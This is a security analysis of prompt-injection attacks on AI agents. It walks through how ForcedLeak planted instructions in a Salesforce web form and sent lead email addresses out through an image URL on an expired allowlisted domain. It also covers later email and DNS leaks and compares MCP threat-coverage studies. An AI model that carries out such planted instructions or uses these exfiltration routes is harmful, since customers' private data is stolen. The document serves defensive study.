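All of these detectors score a session after it has ended. The median ACE session lasted under nine seconds, so even an alert raised immediately afterwards would come too late to stop a stolen key from being sent out. The company could still use the alert to identify which keys to replace.

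## ForcedLeak: what network controls can see

The ACE detectors evaluate a session after it ends, but a control on outgoing traffic can stop stolen data as it leaves. Salesforce had such a control in 2025, when researchers took customer data out of its Agentforce platform. The control let the data through because the destination was on the list of allowed sites.

Companies use Agentforce to build agents that work with their Salesforce customer records. *ForcedLeak* (Noma Security, 2025) describes a chain of weaknesses in Agentforce with a severity of 9.4 out of 10. Noma reported the chain to Salesforce on 28 July 2025. The paper covers Noma's own demonstration and mentions no real victims.

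### From a web form to an outside server

Many companies use a Salesforce feature called Web-to-Lead to collect enquiries from possible customers, known as leads. Anyone can fill in the form, and each submission becomes a customer record. The name, company and email fields hold 40 to 80 characters each, but the description field holds 42,000, which is plenty of room for instructions.

Noma's researchers submitted a form under an invented name, with a numbered list of requests in the description. The list included a harmless question about mixing colours and a request for the email addresses of the company's leads. The last item was a request to end the reply with an image whose web address contained those email addresses.

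The text had no effect until an employee asked the agent about the lead. In the demonstration, the employee told the agent to answer the lead's questions and draft an email with the results. Noma designed this request to resemble routine work, but it also left room for the agent to follow any instructions in the form. The report doesn't show how often the attack worked with other requests, such as one for a short summary.

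The agent looked up the email addresses and put them in the image's URL. Displaying the reply triggered a request containing the full URL, so the researchers' server could log the email addresses even if it had no image to return.

Salesforce tried to prevent this with a content security policy, a list of sites from which a page may load images. The list still included the expired domain my-salesforce-cms.com, which the researchers bought for $5 and used to receive the data. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* notes that the attack had a good chance of going unnoticed because it used a trusted domain.

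### What Salesforce fixed

Salesforce took back the domain and, according to Willison's *ForcedLeak* (2025), corrected the policy. It then added a second control, Trusted URLs, which restricts the web addresses an agent can include in its output. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* dates enforcement to 8 September 2025, more than two weeks before Noma published its report. Administrators have to list every outside domain their agents need, or legitimate links may stop working.

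In an alert quoted by The Hacker News (2025), Salesforce described this as protection "after a successful prompt injection". The control therefore doesn't depend on recognising the planted text, and it doesn't stop the agent from following that text.

In August, Salesforce also began requiring a person's confirmation for some Agentforce actions, such as resetting a password or cancelling an order, according to its *Security Advisories*. The company introduced the requirement to protect against prompt injection in general and did not mention ForcedLeak. Confirmation for those actions would not have stopped Noma's demonstration, because the agent only read records and wrote a reply.

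### What each control reads

The table shows what four kinds of control could have read if they had been on the route of the data or the agent's calls.

| Control | What it reads | What it could have read in ForcedLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Destination filter | The name or network address of the site | A connection to an allowed domain |
| Traffic monitor | Destination, time and volume | A small request at about the time the reply appeared |
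| Decrypting proxy, or the program that makes the request | The full request | The email addresses inside the image address |
| Gateway | Tool calls routed through it | The search for leads, but not the image request |

The image URL used HTTPS, which encrypts everything after the site's name, including the email addresses it carried. An ordinary destination filter could have read the site's name but not the email addresses.

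A company's own filter might still have blocked the request if its rules differed from Salesforce's. For example, some filters reject recently registered domains. A lapsed domain normally gets a new registration date when someone buys it, so such a rule could have blocked this one even though its name had been trusted for years.

A traffic monitor also records the time and size of each transfer, which helps detect large thefts and connections outside working hours. ForcedLeak showed neither sign, because it ran only when an employee used the agent and it sent very little data. A hundred email addresses of 25 characters each come to about 2.5 kilobytes, too little to stand out among ordinary web traffic. A monitor that keeps a history could have flagged the site as new to the company, but employees visit new sites every day.

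A company can read the content of its encrypted traffic by sending it through a proxy that decrypts, inspects and re-encrypts it. A rule could then search outgoing URLs for email addresses. The rule would also match some legitimate links, such as newsletter unsubscribe links, and an attacker could evade it by asking the agent to encode the data first.

The program that handles the text can also inspect it before encryption, as Trusted URLs does. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* says that the agent removes web addresses by default until an administrator adds their sites to the trusted list. The control has access to the whole address but filters by destination, so customer data in a link to a trusted site could still get through.

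Noma documented one working leak and did not test detectors, so its report gives no recall or false-positive rate for these controls. The closest result from the ACE experiment is for Falco's rule on connections to unusual ports. If 2% of sessions contained an attack, about 6% of the rule's alerts would be correct at the rates measured in that experiment. The rule also used system calls rather than captured network traffic, and it would have missed ForcedLeak because the leak used an ordinary web connection.

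### Why an allowed destination is not enough

An administrator who adds a domain to an allowlist is trusting whoever controls it at the time. The domain can later pass to someone else while it is still on the list, as happened here. Regular checks that each domain still belongs to the expected owner would have exposed the problem without any knowledge of prompt injection.

Many people may use an allowed site even when its owner stays the same. The policy printed in Noma's report also allowed images from any address under amazonaws.com and cloudinary.com, where unrelated customers can host files. Noma doesn't report trying to send data through either service, but the expired domain may not have been the only way to get data out. PromptArmor, a security firm, advises Salesforce customers not to use wildcard entries that cover sites hosting other people's content. It also recommends separately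 blocking images from a site unless the agent needs to display them.

Narrower entries don't always help, because the attacker may use the same service as the company. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* describes the ContextCrush attack, in which planted instructions made a coding agent copy local files into an attacker-controlled GitHub issue. A software company can hardly block GitHub to prevent this. In the postmark-mcp case, the copied emails also left through the mail service the agent was supposed to use.

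To tell a legitimate transfer from a theft, someone has to know what is being sent, who will receive it and whether the user's task requires it. The destination can at most partly identify the recipient.

### What a gateway adds

A gateway can inspect a tool call in much more detail than a network filter can. In ForcedLeak, a gateway between the agent and the customer records could have logged a search for the leads' email addresses, which looks odd next to a request about one lead. But to detect the mismatch, the gateway would also need the employee's request and a rule or model to compare it with the search.

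A gateway that checks tool calls would not have inspected the image request, because the image loaded when the agent's reply was displayed, without a separate tool call. If the agent had sent the data with an email tool, a gateway on that route could have checked the recipient and the message before the tool ran.

Gateways cover only the calls an administrator routes through them. Many MCP servers run on the same computer as the agent and exchange messages with it directly. A call to one of these may produce no network traffic, so neither a gateway elsewhere on the network nor a traffic monitor would record it. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) conclude in *guardscope* that a control's placement determines which actions it can check and how much detail is available to it.

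Even with a complete log of what an agent sends to a tool and what comes back, defenders largely have to guess which sentence in a skill led to an action, according to a Noma white paper summarised by Help Net Security. The same difficulty applies to a sentence in a customer record.

### Blocking the transfer and finding the cause

Stopping an agent from sending data out is a sensible defence. Willison, who named the "lethal trifecta", argues that the only reliable way to prevent this kind of theft is to remove one of the trifecta's three conditions, and that the ability to send data out is generally the easiest to remove. The three conditions often occur together. In Noma's review of popular MCP servers and skills, half of the servers that could communicate externally also had access to private data and untrusted input in the same set of tools.

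Removing that ability completely is harder than closing one route, as a later Salesforce case shows. In April 2026, OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) reported that Capsule Security had found ways to extract company data from Salesforce's Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, again through public forms. Salesforce and Microsoft both released patches. According to Claw Times, a small site relaying reports by CSO Online and VentureBeat, the Agentforce data left by email, which a list of trusted web addresses would not have blocked. Salesforce reportedly fixed "the specific scenario described" and now requires human confirmation by default before an agent sends email.

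The third case, a year later, used the same Web-to-Lead forms as ForcedLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* reports that Zenity Labs used an attack it called SalesBleed to make an agent reveal company names and deal sizes. The data left through DNS, the system that computers use to look up a site's network address. An attacker who controls a domain can receive data hidden in the names being looked up, without any connection to a website. This method evaded Trusted URLs until Salesforce finished fixing the control on 18 August 2026.

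In all three cases, an outsider's text reached the agent through a public form and the agent acted on it. Salesforce blocked each route by which data left, but the later cases show that its agents could still treat text in a form as instructions. In its statement about the first fix, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, the company claimed only that the patches stopped output from going to untrusted addresses, and it called prompt injection "a complex and evolving area".

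Blocking a transfer does not remove the planted text from the customer record. Another employee's request could activate the text again, and it might contain instructions that involve no transfer, such as changing other records. Noma therefore advised companies to turn on Trusted URLs and search their existing leads for unusual instructions.

Investigating the block can help them find the text. A log of blocked requests gives a time and perhaps a user, but probably not the record that caused the request. Salesforce offers a separate monitoring service that logs which records and fields an agent retrieves. An investigator could use the time of the blocked request to find the agent's session, then read the records the agent opened just before the request.

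Another weakness was that when an employee asked about one lead, the agent could also retrieve the other leads' email addresses. In SalesBleed, too, Zenity Labs noted that the planted text could have requested anything the agent's query tool could reach. If Agentforce had limited the agent to the lead the employee named, the planted instructions could still have misled it, but it could not have sent the other customers' data by any route.

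## Two counts of the threats that existing tools cover

The controls that could have stopped ForcedLeak belong to different parts of the system, and a company that buys one security tool may not know which parts the tool leaves unprotected.

Two studies from 2026 count the threats that existing tools cover in systems built on MCP. *MCP-38* lists 38 categories of threat and compares five tools against them. *MCP-DPT* lists 49 attacks and 13 defences, and assigns each attack to the part of the system that should stop it. Both find large gaps in coverage, but neither reports running any of the tools.

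### Where the 38 categories come from

*MCP-38* starts from the MCP specification and lists what an attacker could control, inject, forge or exhaust at four points: the user's approvals, the agent's side of the connection, the messages, and the server. It then compares this list with existing catalogues, such as the AI risk lists from OWASP, a software-security nonprofit. It merges threats that have the same cause and splits those that need different fixes.

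They kept a threat only if they found evidence that someone had carried it out, in a laboratory or in real use. Finally, they sorted the threats into five groups by the kind of fix each one required, such as cleaning up tool descriptions or verifying a server's identity.

The total of 38 depends on how finely the threats are divided. One category covers approval requests that mislead the user, and another covers requests so frequent that the user stops reading them, though frequent requests also appear as an example in the first category. A tool that handles two narrow categories therefore scores higher than a tool that handles one broad category, even if the threats in the broad category cause more harm. The total also includes the lack of a log of the agent's actions, which is a missing safeguard and not an attack.

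### Eighteen categories or ten

Three of the five tools are scanners. The other two, from Akto and Promptfoo, are proxies that check an agent's traffic during use. According to *MCP-38*, the five together cover at most 18 of the 38 categories, but its table lists only ten:

| Tool | Categories listed |
|---|---|
| Enkrypt AI's scanner | Command injection, file exposure, poisoned tool descriptions, runaway resource use |
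| mcp-scan | Poisoned tool descriptions, imitation of another tool, change after approval, private facts pieced together from several sources |
| Akto's proxy | Command injection, file exposure, leaks through tool output, private facts pieced together |
| Promptfoo's proxy | Misuse of a server's privileges, leaks through tool output, private facts pieced together |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Command injection, sandbox escape |

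The paper doesn't explain the difference. The lists total 17 if repeats are counted, so double counting could account for most of the gap. If the table is right, no tool covers the other 28 categories. These include credential theft and malicious code in server packages, the category that fits postmark-mcp.

The text lists seven categories that existing tools don't cover. One is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker's instructions arrive in a document, web page or database record. *MCP-38* describes a 2025 case in which attackers put malicious files in public GitHub repositories. When a developer's assistant read one, the instructions made it send out data from the developer's private repositories. ForcedLeak also belongs in this category. A scan of tool descriptions would miss such instructions.

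Another uncovered category is approval fatigue. A server requests permission for so many small operations that the user starts clicking "approve" without reading, and then the server makes a harmful request. A log would show that the user approved every action. *MCP-38* recommends limiting how often approval dialogs appear and making dangerous requests look different from routine ones. The developers of the agent runtime would have to make those changes.

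### First and fallback places of defence

For each attack, *MCP-DPT* names a first place of defence, the earliest point where someone has enough information and authority to prevent the attack. It also names a fallback, which limits the damage if the first defence fails. The researchers chose these places based on who controls each part of the system, and did not consider how often attacks happen or succeed.

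Their worked example is a server that changes after approval. Suppose a company installs a currency converter. The registry checks the converter's description and declared tools, then a user approves it while it is still harmless. A month later, the converter starts reading files unrelated to currencies.

The first defences are the registry and the approval step, which can refuse the server but can't observe behaviour that hasn't started yet. The fallback is the host, the study's term for the application that runs the agent. The host is running when the behaviour changes, so it may be able to detect the change and block the tool.

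A registry could do more if it compared each new version with the last. However, *Same Name, Different Server* found no tool definitions in any of the official MCP registry's 72,606 version records, so the registry has nothing to compare when a tool's description changes. Falling back on the host can fail too, since a host that checked only the agent's calls would have missed the hidden recipient in postmark-mcp.

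The study uses this attack as its main illustration, but the coverage table has no row for it, so readers can't compare how the 13 defences handle it.

### Which layers have few defences

*MCP-DPT* divides an MCP system into six layers and reports the share of each layer's attacks that each defence covers. The last column below averages those shares over the 13 defences.

| Layer | What it includes | Attacks | Best single defence | Average |
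|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model and its safety training | 9 | 44% | 16% |
| Host | The application that runs the agent | 13 | 38% | 14% |
| Client | The software that connects the host to servers | 11 | 36% | 12% |
| Server | The tools and the code behind them | 6 | 50% | 24% |
| Transport | The connection between agent and server | 4 | 50% | 8% |
| Registry and supply chain | Publication, versions and updates | 6 | 100% | 26% |

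The study concludes that defences cluster around tools, while the host, transport and supply chain have few. Its figures support this for the host and for transport, where ten of the 13 defences cover none of the four attacks. But the registry and supply chain have the highest average coverage, and one passage describes the registry as among the best-protected layers.

The reason may be how the researchers classified the attacks. They put tool poisoning in the registry layer, so a scanner that reads tool descriptions gets credit for protecting the supply chain. Five of the layer's six attacks depend on misleading names or descriptions. None involves a harmful update to a package that users already trust, so a high score is little evidence of protection against another attack like postmark-mcp.

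The individual percentages are unreliable because the study's two coverage tables disagree. ToolHive, a product for running MCP servers securely, covers all six registry attacks in the summary table but none in the detailed one. Cisco's mcp-scanner covers five attacks in the detailed table and apparently two in the summary. Both tables show weak protection of transport and the host.

Experiments in *When MCP Servers Attack* also suggest that hosts offered little protection in 2025. The researchers built one malicious server for each of 12 kinds of attack. They tried ten of the servers on three hosts with five models, running each attack 15 times per combination. Six attacks succeeded every time, including malicious startup commands and harmful code hidden in a tool. The hosts did not check the startup settings or compare what a tool did with its stated purpose.

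The host can affect whether an attack succeeds. With GPT-4o, a poisoned tool description worked every time on a simple host called fast-agent and never on Cursor. When the researchers gave fast-agent Cursor's system prompt, the success rate fell to 6.7%, or one run in 15. But with three other models, the attack worked on Cursor at least 93% of the time, so the protection depended on both the prompt and the model. Neither coverage study counts system prompts as a defence.

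### How the two counts differ

The table in *MCP-38* includes ten of the paper's 38 threat categories, about a quarter. In the detailed table in *MCP-DPT*, at least eight of the 49 attacks have no defence, four of them in the host layer, so up to 41 (84%) have at least one. The two shares can't be compared directly, because *MCP-DPT* includes more than twice as many tools, divides the threats differently, and has a looser standard for counting an attack as covered.

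The studies also disagree about mcp-scan, which appears in both. *MCP-38* says that none of the five tools it examines covers instructions hidden in data. *MCP-DPT* credits mcp-scan with covering malicious content in files and prompt injection, which the paper defines to include text from tool output and outside sources.

The papers' descriptions of the scanner make this more puzzling. *MCP-38* says that mcp-scan can also check traffic during use, when such data arrives, but does not count it as covering this threat. *MCP-DPT* does count it, but classes mcp-scan as a tool that works only before execution.

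These disagreements are possible because the assignments rest on judgement. *MCP-DPT* acknowledges this, and counts a defence as covering an attack if it could "reasonably detect, block, or constrain" it under common assumptions, whatever its measured accuracy. *MCP-38* says its researchers "evaluated" the five tools, but it describes no test cases, tool versions or rule for counting a detection. It cites product pages and code repositories for the tools, so it probably relies on the makers' own descriptions.

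### Why coverage is not detection

A tool can address a category and still miss most of the attacks in it. The share of all attacks that a set of tools catches depends on how common each category is and on the tools' recall in it:

share caught = *p*₁*r*₁ + *p*₂*r*₂ + … + *p*₃₈*r*₃₈

Here *p* is a category's share of all attacks, and *r* is the tools' combined recall for that category. A coverage table shows only whether *r* is supposed to be above zero. Tools that caught 40% of the attacks in ten of the 38 categories and none in the rest would catch about 11% of all attacks if attacks were spread evenly over the categories. With the same coverage, they would catch 32% if 80% of attacks fell in those ten categories.

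*MCP-DPT* counts 11 of its 13 defences as covering tool poisoning, but the pattern rules in one of them, Cisco's mcp-scanner, did no better than chance when King and colleagues tested them.

*When MCP Servers Attack* tested several scanners, including two of the tools in *MCP-38*. AI-Infra-Guard, using GPT-4o, detected four of the ten servers with poisoned tool descriptions, as many as mcp-scan, even though *MCP-38* doesn't list poisoned descriptions among the threats that AI-Infra-Guard covers.

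AI-Infra-Guard also detected all ten servers with malicious startup code. These servers seem to belong in the category for malicious packages, where *MCP-38* lists no tool, so an empty cell in a coverage table can be wrong too. The test used 2025 versions of both scanners. The researchers assembled the servers from a small set of parts, so ten servers of one kind are less varied than ten real attacks.

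Coverage tables also leave out cost and scanning time. In that test, AI-Infra-Guard took about ten minutes per server and cost about $0.50. At that rate, scanning the 21,643 servers that *Same Name, Different Server* found in the official registry would cost about $10,800 and take about 150 days if the scans ran one at a time.

The counts also leave out false alarms. The scanner built for *Same Name, Different Server* has rules for eight classes of weakness, so a coverage table would mark all eight as covered. A reviewer checked 42 findings in each of seven classes; the accuracy results don't include the eighth, tool poisoning. Of the findings about dependencies without fixed versions, 39 were correct (93%), compared with seven of those about command injection (17%). A missing version number is visible in a single line of a file, but command injection depends on whether untrusted input later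 reaches a command.

Reading a scanner's source code isn't a reliable substitute for running it. The security company Adversa AI found that its predictions from the source code of skill scanners were wrong in 53 of 77 comparable cases.

*Exposed by Design* (2026) ran full tests on 414 MCP servers reachable over the internet, covering ten categories of weakness, and 68 of the vulnerabilities it found now have entries in GitHub's advisory database. The paper did not test security tools, but these confirmed flaws could serve as test cases for them. The results would replace some of the ticks in these tables with measured recall.
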